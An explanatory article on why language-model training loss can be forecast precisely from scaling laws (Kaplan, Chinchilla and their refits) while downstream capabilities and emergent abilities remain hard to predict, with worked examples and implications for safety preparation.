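# Why AI training loss can be forecast precisely and AI capabilities cannot

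## What is being predicted: loss, test scores and dates

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to estimate how well an AI system will perform before anyone has built or tested it. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text. Developers want forecasts because a big training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and they want to know beforehand what they will get for the money. Safety teams and governments want them because a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs protections in place before its release, and those take time to build.

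A developer can usually predict a model's training loss closely from runs thousands of times smaller than the final one, but predictions of what the same model will be able to do have often been far off.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and is scored on the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 2.3 nats for a probability of 0.1, and zero if the model was certain of the token.

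The average penalty over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Training lowers this average on the training text, but a model can do this partly by memorising the text. Forecasters therefore care about the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. From here on, "pretraining loss" means this held-out loss.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The two tokens above have an average loss of about 1.5, so their perplexity is about 4.5. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 (*perplexity what it means*, a question-and-answer page on Raschka's site). "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

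*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the usual explanation among people who train language models of why predicting the next word matters. It describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to building a predictor, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. On this view, most of a model's intelligence comes from the compression, and other techniques harness it.

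Loss figures are directly comparable only when the test text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, stay the same. A tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces gives the model more and easier guesses, so the loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models look better in a direct comparison of loss per token.

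### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training changes them a little at a time so that the loss falls. The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens the model processes, D. Together they largely determine the training compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in the run:

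C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the correction takes about four more operations. In models that use only part of their network for a given token, N includes only the parameters in that part.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, in which a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives the same figure. The Commission sets its threshold for "general-purpose" models at 10²³ FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it preferred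 to use a single threshold that people can estimate rather than a list of tasks or capabilities. Compute is much easier to work out before a run begins than capabilities are.

### Power laws, fitting and extrapolation

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. The best-known ones are the Kaplan law of 2020 and the Chinchilla law of 2022. Most scaling laws are power laws, and for compute a common form is

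L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains because nobody can always know the next word of a text. A sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. The invented example below has a floor of 1.00 and an exponent of 0.1.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Logarithm (base 10) of the loss above the floor |
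|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.59 | 1.59 | 0.20 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.26 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 10²¹ | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the last column by 0.1, so the loss above the floor falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Halving this excess loss from 1.00 to 0.50 takes about a thousand times as much compute.

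To fit the law, a developer trains the four small models, measures their losses, and picks the floor, height and exponent that bring the curve closest to the measurements. The developer then extrapolates by reading the curve outside the range of those measurements, here at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest small run. Suppose the developer has the loss at 10²¹ FLOP right, but the true exponent is 0.09, ten per cent below the fitted one. The big model's loss is then 1.54 instead of the forecast 1.50. The forecast is off by less than three per cent, and this low sensitivity to mistakes in the exponent is a large part of why loss forecasts look so good.

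Loss forecasts still have limits. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast reaches, and that having to estimate the floor adds to this uncertainty. The fitted curve also applies only to one family of models, which share an architecture, a training recipe and a mix of data. Changing the data or method can move both the slope and the floor. Developers can guard against some of these problems by leaving a few of the small runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them.

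### Benchmarks and post-training

People want a model for downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, rather than for its loss. Researchers measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields 25% on average, which is called the test's chance level. Guessing on a hundred such questions will usually produce 17 to 33 correct answers, so if a small model scores 28%, a forecaster has almost nothing to fit a curve to.

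The same arithmetic gives the error bars on a test score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With 1,000 questions and the same accuracy, the interval shrinks to about 57% to 63%. A forecast needs a wider error bar because the fitted curve is also uncertain. That error bar is usually valid only if the formula has the right shape. If the true curve bends beyond the data, the result can fall far outside the predicted range.

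After pretraining and before release, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. This stage, called post-training, does not affect the pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling law, says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

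AI capabilities can improve greatly while loss barely changes. OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A change of tokenizer between them may make the comparison less exact. Still, GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found the same tendency across the field during 2025.

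Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of the effect for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So perhaps half the improvement would not have shown up in the loss.

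### Three forecasts that people confuse

"How good will the next model be?" can mean at least three things, and forecasting one of them accurately is weak evidence that the others can be.

The easiest case is a developer predicting how the next model in its own family will score at a given amount of compute, because the developer controls the data and the training recipe and can run as many small experiments as its budget allows. It can predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, or predict the score directly from compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar capabilities, even when their size or architecture differs, as long as the mix of training data stays fixed. But the relationship between loss and capability varies widely between tasks, and for some tasks capability does not improve predictably or steadily as loss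 falls. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions, but that extending scaling laws from loss to tasks in general has proved much noisier.

An outsider may want to predict scores for models from different developers. These models differ in their data mixes and tokenizers, and each company does its own post-training, which can shift scores considerably without any change in pretraining compute. Companies also rarely publish their losses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists an existing approach that does not use loss and instead infers an underlying level of capability from the benchmark scores of public models. This gives the forecaster many more models to study, but no control over their training.

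Policymakers mostly want to know how good the best model will be on a given date. Scaling laws don't include dates, so the forecaster also has to predict how much companies will spend on compute, how much their methods will improve, what post-training will add and when they will release their models. If the invented law above is exactly right and the starting point is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, doubling the compute of the largest run every year gives a loss of 1.44 after two years, while increasing it fivefold every year gives 1.36. That gap is twice as large as the one the mistaken exponent produced, and it comes only from the difference in spending.

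A trend over time can break sharply even for loss, the most predictable quantity in the field. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the old line would have given forecasts that were much too high. This need not mean that any law relating loss to compute failed, since compute may have grown faster or methods may have improved.

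### The puzzle, and why it matters for safety

Loss and capability come out of the same training run, and lower loss generally goes with better models, but people can forecast loss to within a few per cent and have much more trouble forecasting capability. Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on some skill in chemistry, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has nearly mastered the skill, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats. A smooth average can therefore hide many abrupt changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that while the average loss follows its smooth curve, some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse.

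Performance on long tasks is also hard to forecast because a small improvement in each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives an example from chip manufacturing. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole process succeeds 37% of the time, and raising each step to 99.99% brings that to 90%. Such changes may be one source of emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones.

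Davidmanheim quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, said of the same chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

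Without reliable forecasts of capabilities, safety teams have less time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. It also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk. As an example, if a company needs six months to build and check a safeguard against misuse in biology, pretraining takes three months, and post-training and testing take two, a safety team that waits for the test results starts work at about the moment the company wants to release. A correct forecast on the first day of training gives the team only five months, so it needs the forecast at least a month before training begins. That is harder than the developer's question about the next model in a family, because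 the company may not yet have settled the compute, the data or the post-training.

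## How precisely the loss law is known: Kaplan, Chinchilla and their refits

Two papers supply most of the formulas developers use to forecast loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to models trained at OpenAI. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a different formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model DeepMind built to test it. Both formulas fit their data well, but they led to conflicting recommendations about how large a model should be. A 2024 replication also found that the constants published for Chinchilla were wrong.

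### The two laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text was up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When a single resource holds the model back, its loss follows one of these formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) ∝ C^(−0.050)

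The compute formula assumes the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by about 11%.

None of these formulas has a floor, so all must fail eventually. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their compute and data laws contradict each other beyond around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move this crossing point by a factor of ten in either direction. Chinchilla's training run came close to that amount of compute two years later.

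Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula does have a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The N term is the loss added by having a finite model, even a perfectly trained one, and the D term is the loss added by stopping after a finite amount of text. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. Almost nine-tenths of that is irreducible, so a forecast can be quite wrong about the part that depends on scale and still be close in percentage terms.

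To see how loss falls with compute, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would each lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D, and putting them back into the formula, gives three power laws:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

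With Chinchilla's published exponents, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it. Kaplan's exponent of −0.050 applies to the whole loss, so the two can't be compared directly. At a loss of 2.5, about a third of the loss lies above Chinchilla's floor, so the equivalent exponent for the whole loss is about a third of −0.154, or roughly −0.05. The two curves therefore have nearly the same slope at that point.

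### Why loss follows a smooth curve

Loss is an average over many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. If the penalty on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens were independent, the sampling error of the average would be about 0.0001 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error is larger, but still much smaller than the error on a test with a few hundred questions. Training adds more noise. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing a run's random seed moves its loss by roughly 0.02 nats.

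Loss is also continuous, so it reflects partial progress. A model that raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2% lowers its loss on that token by 0.69 nats, even if its best guess is still wrong. Training minimises this same loss, so forecasters measure nearly the same quantity that training improves.

These points explain why the curve is smooth, but not why it is a power law. In Zhao and Ren's simple model, text contains many patterns, and the rarer ones contribute less to the loss. If a language model learns each pattern completely the first time it appears in training, that pattern's contribution to the loss disappears in one jump. If frequency and importance both fall as power laws from the most common pattern to the rarest, the expected loss from patterns not yet seen also falls as a power law as training continues.

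In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from statistics of the text. Correlations between words weaken as the distance between them grows. In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D, so more data lets a model use words further back, which reduces its uncertainty about the next token. If correlations fall as distance to the power −b, and the remaining uncertainty falls as context length to the power −g, then the excess loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

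The measured g was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents matched the curves of models trained on each. These were small corpora, and only the amount of data limited the models, so the theory hasn't been tested on anything like a frontier training run. If it holds for those runs too, the exponent is a property of the text, which would explain why a new data mix can change it.

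### The disagreement over model size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave 0.50.
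- They chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the bottom of each curve. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted the formula above to all the runs. This gave 0.46.

On these estimates, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 for model size gives a model about five times as large as an exponent of 0.50.

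DeepMind tested its answer by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule, so runs cut short didn't benefit from this decay. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result on two datasets and correcting one thing at a time. They found that careful learning-rate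 decay was not essential and that three other factors accounted for the gap: the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero), and not tuning the optimiser separately for each scale. After correcting these, they found excellent agreement with Chinchilla.

The warmup shows how such a detail can distort a scaling law. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that is the entire training run of a model with 80 million parameters. The long warmup therefore put small models at a disadvantage in short runs, and many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

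Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, nearly reproduced Kaplan's exponent without training any models. Kaplan's parameter count had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a small share of a large model, but in Pearce and Song's approximation it is as big as the rest of the network when the rest has about 10 million parameters. They generated artificial training curves from Chinchilla's law for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and fitted a power law. The resulting exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73.

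Both explanations, though different in detail, attribute the error to small models. A straight line looked right over Kaplan's range but extrapolated badly to models a hundred times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature in their own data, where lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results had different slopes. They noted that the best large models might be even smaller than their law implied.

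An error this large in the model-size exponent could go unnoticed because loss is not very sensitive to the split between parameters and data. Kaplan calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

### The replication of Chinchilla

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the third of DeepMind's methods, the fitted formula. They didn't have the original data, so they used a scatter plot from DeepMind's paper, recovering each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left five runs out of the main fit because these had very little training text for their model size and unusually high losses.

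The published formula fitted the recovered data badly, mostly because its constants had been rounded. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The unrounded values, left in comments in the paper's source file, still fitted significantly worse than the best-fitting values. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program, which was supposed to adjust the constants until the total mismatch stopped shrinking, had stopped too early. They had averaged the mismatch over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers too small for the program's stopping rule.

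The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. DeepMind had refitted the formula on random subsets of its data to see how much the results varied, but the program barely moved from its starting point each time. The paper therefore gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval around 50 times as wide. They calculated that a range as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

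The table compares DeepMind's unrounded constants with those from the two refits. Standard errors are in brackets. The last three rows apply each set of constants to three training runs.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
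| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Loss: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Loss: 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

B varies thirtyfold across the columns, but all three formulas give the same loss for the billion-parameter model, which is well inside the range of the data. They agree there because the constants can compensate for one another. A higher floor leaves less loss for the data term to account for, and a larger B with a larger β gives nearly the same curve over the sizes that DeepMind tested. The formulas diverge only outside that range. For the trillion-parameter model, which needs about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, the forecasts differ by up to 0.14 nats, or nearly 8%. Some of that gap is due to DeepMind's error, but the two refits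 alone differ by 0.06 nats, even though their data differ by only five runs out of 245.

Chinchilla's practical advice held up better than its constants. DeepMind's faulty fit implied that the model should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the 20 that Chinchilla was actually trained on. The refit gives about 20. But for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40, so the best model for that budget could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

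### Fragile fits and badly tuned small models

Researchers checked Chinchilla because it was unusually influential. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to reproduce their results. They then varied choices such as the form of the law and the fitting method, and showed that the conclusions could change significantly. They offered a reporting checklist but knew of no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

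Some of the fragility comes from the developer's choice of runs. If every small run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and the developer cannot tell how much each contributed. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested laws fitted to runs of this kind on models with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and one of Kaplan's formulas explained 50%. DeepMind's problem with the fitting program also recurred. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the program left two of the four constants at their starting values.

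Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), however, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the inputs to DeepMind's analysis in several ways and found that its guidance on model size held up. The fitted constants could still be fragile, because two of DeepMind's three methods did not use the fitted formula.

Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked at why scaling laws based on small models have a poor reputation. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size they tried many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per training step), and kept the best result. With four combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 the law was too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly,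 and with 256 it was accurate. With their full search, the typical error on the largest model was about 0.004 bits per character.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations on the smallest model therefore has a 72% chance of finding none that come that close. When that happens, the measured loss is too high for small models and the fitted curve is too steep.

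Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, the issue Pearce and Song had raised, and it mattered much less here. All six gave a reasonable law for loss. In line with Porian's result, a law appeared even without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, but lowering it cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

Even with this careful tuning, the irreducible loss remained uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart beyond it, because each sample gave a very different irreducible loss. The further a forecast extends, the more it depends on that number, and the losses of small models are far too high to measure it.

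### How the error grows with distance

The effect of a wrong exponent is easy to calculate for a law without a floor, L = A × C^(−α). Suppose that the fitted curve has the right loss at compute C₀, and that its exponent is wrong by δ. At a larger compute C, the ratio of the predicted loss to the true loss is (C/C₀)^δ or its inverse, depending on the direction of the mistake. For small errors,

relative error in loss ≈ δ × ln(C/C₀)

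If Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is off by 0.002, or 4%, the forecast loss for a run with 1,000 times the compute is off by about 1.4%, which is the error in the exponent multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.9). At a loss of 2.0, that is 0.028 nats. Each further factor of ten in compute adds only about half a percentage point to the error.

This calculation ignores any error in the curve's height. Lourie and colleagues give a formula that covers errors in both height and slope, for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of loss and compute. The logarithm of the forecast loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses. With four small runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and a forecast at 10²⁴, the weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 3% too high, the forecast for the big model is about 3.3% too low. Kaplan's seed noise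 of 0.02 nats is about 0.7% of a loss of 3. If each of the four measurements has an independent random error of that size, the forecast has a standard error of about 1.4%, twice as large.

When the law has a floor, a wrong exponent affects only the loss above it. That part of the loss shrinks as compute grows, but an error in the floor stays the same size, so it makes up almost all of the forecast error in a very long extrapolation.

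Tests on real training runs also show errors growing as forecasts reach further beyond the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to a large grid of runs and found about three times as much error far outside the fitted range as inside it, even though the formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the runs used for the fit. On a sparser selection of runs, the error grew about fourfold, and an alternative formula proposed in the paper cut the error far outside the range to roughly a sixth. Error bars calculated from Chinchilla's formula alone would have left out the error that comes from the choice of formula.

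### One recipe and one data mix

A developer can therefore forecast loss well even if the individual constants are unreliable, provided the new model is not too far from the measured ones and shares their recipe and training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted Chinchilla's formula to DeepMind's runs on C4, a public collection of web text, and obtained a floor of about 1.87 and exponents of 0.353. They also pointed out that for Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind's results imply a best size of 73 billion parameters on C4 and 40 billion on DeepMind's own web text. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference in text may not explain the whole gap. The rate at which the best size grows with compute varied less between datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

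An error of one or two per cent in loss can also matter more than it seems. Moving from Gopher's mix of parameters and data to Chinchilla's lowers the loss by only 0.026 nats according to the 240-run refit, or 0.046 according to DeepMind's original constants. The 0.028-nat error in the example above is about as large as the refit's figure, yet the two models' MMLU scores were 7.6 percentage points apart. Some of that difference may be due to Chinchilla's better optimiser, which the formula leaves out.

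## Sudden gains on tasks: real thresholds or effects of scoring

By 2022, researchers knew of many tasks on which the smaller models in a family did no better than guessing but a larger one did well. If such jumps are real, a developer could forecast the loss of its next model perfectly and still not know that the model would gain a new ability. If they come from how researchers score the answers, a better measure might give some warning.

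### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores stay close to chance up to a certain scale and then climb well above chance. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

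Most of Wei and colleagues' examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved problems and the model gets no further training. Many came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Its tasks include unscrambling the letters of a word, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and answering questions in Persian. The table gives some of the scales at which Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear.

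| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, comparing a word's meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

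These scales are approximate. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger one used more than 13 times as much compute, so an ability that first appeared in it could have begun anywhere in between. The scale also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this.

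Flat scores can mislead forecasters, as the Word in Context benchmark illustrates. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google instead scaled up the same basic design, and PaLM scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

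Whether a method improves a model can also depend on the model's size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon lowered this threshold by getting the technique to work at 11 billion parameters with a different architecture.

### How scoring can turn a slope into a jump

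Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
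|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

When all 20 tokens of an answer must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of token errors, but the model still fails on most questions. At 0.99, it succeeds on most of them. The success rate is the exponential of minus 20 times the average loss on the answer's tokens. If that loss falls as a power law with model size, the success rate can stay near zero for a long stretch and then climb steeply on a graph with a logarithmic scale for model size.

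Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

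For BIG-bench they used a measure of suddenness that the benchmark's developers had proposed. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical step from one model size to the next, where "typical" means the square root of the median squared step. If five models score 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 44%, the gap is 43 points and the typical step is 1 point, so the measure is 43. If the scores rose from 1% to 44% in four equal steps, it would be 4. But the measure is sensitive to noise. If the first three steps were 0.1 points instead of 1, with the same 40-point jump at the end, it would be 403.

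Because a high value only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of cases that Wei had identified by hand. More than 92% of the BIG-bench cases on the list occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first. This figure is the share of claimed jumps that occurred under those rules, not the share that disappeared after rescoring, and it may partly reflect how often BIG-bench uses the rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, those jumps disappeared.

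Researchers have also created sudden jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer was blunter in public than in the paper. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Its experiments covered only some of the cases, partly because several of the models were private.

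A 20-token program with one wrong token may not run, and its user then gains little from the 19 correct ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects that a smooth alternative measure does not explain the sudden rise in the score people want. For such tasks, the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

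### Measuring success rates close to zero

Small test sets make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is. In the 20-token example, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets a whole answer right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 92% chance of scoring zero. A much weaker model will almost certainly score zero too, so the test cannot distinguish the two. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model performed above chance.

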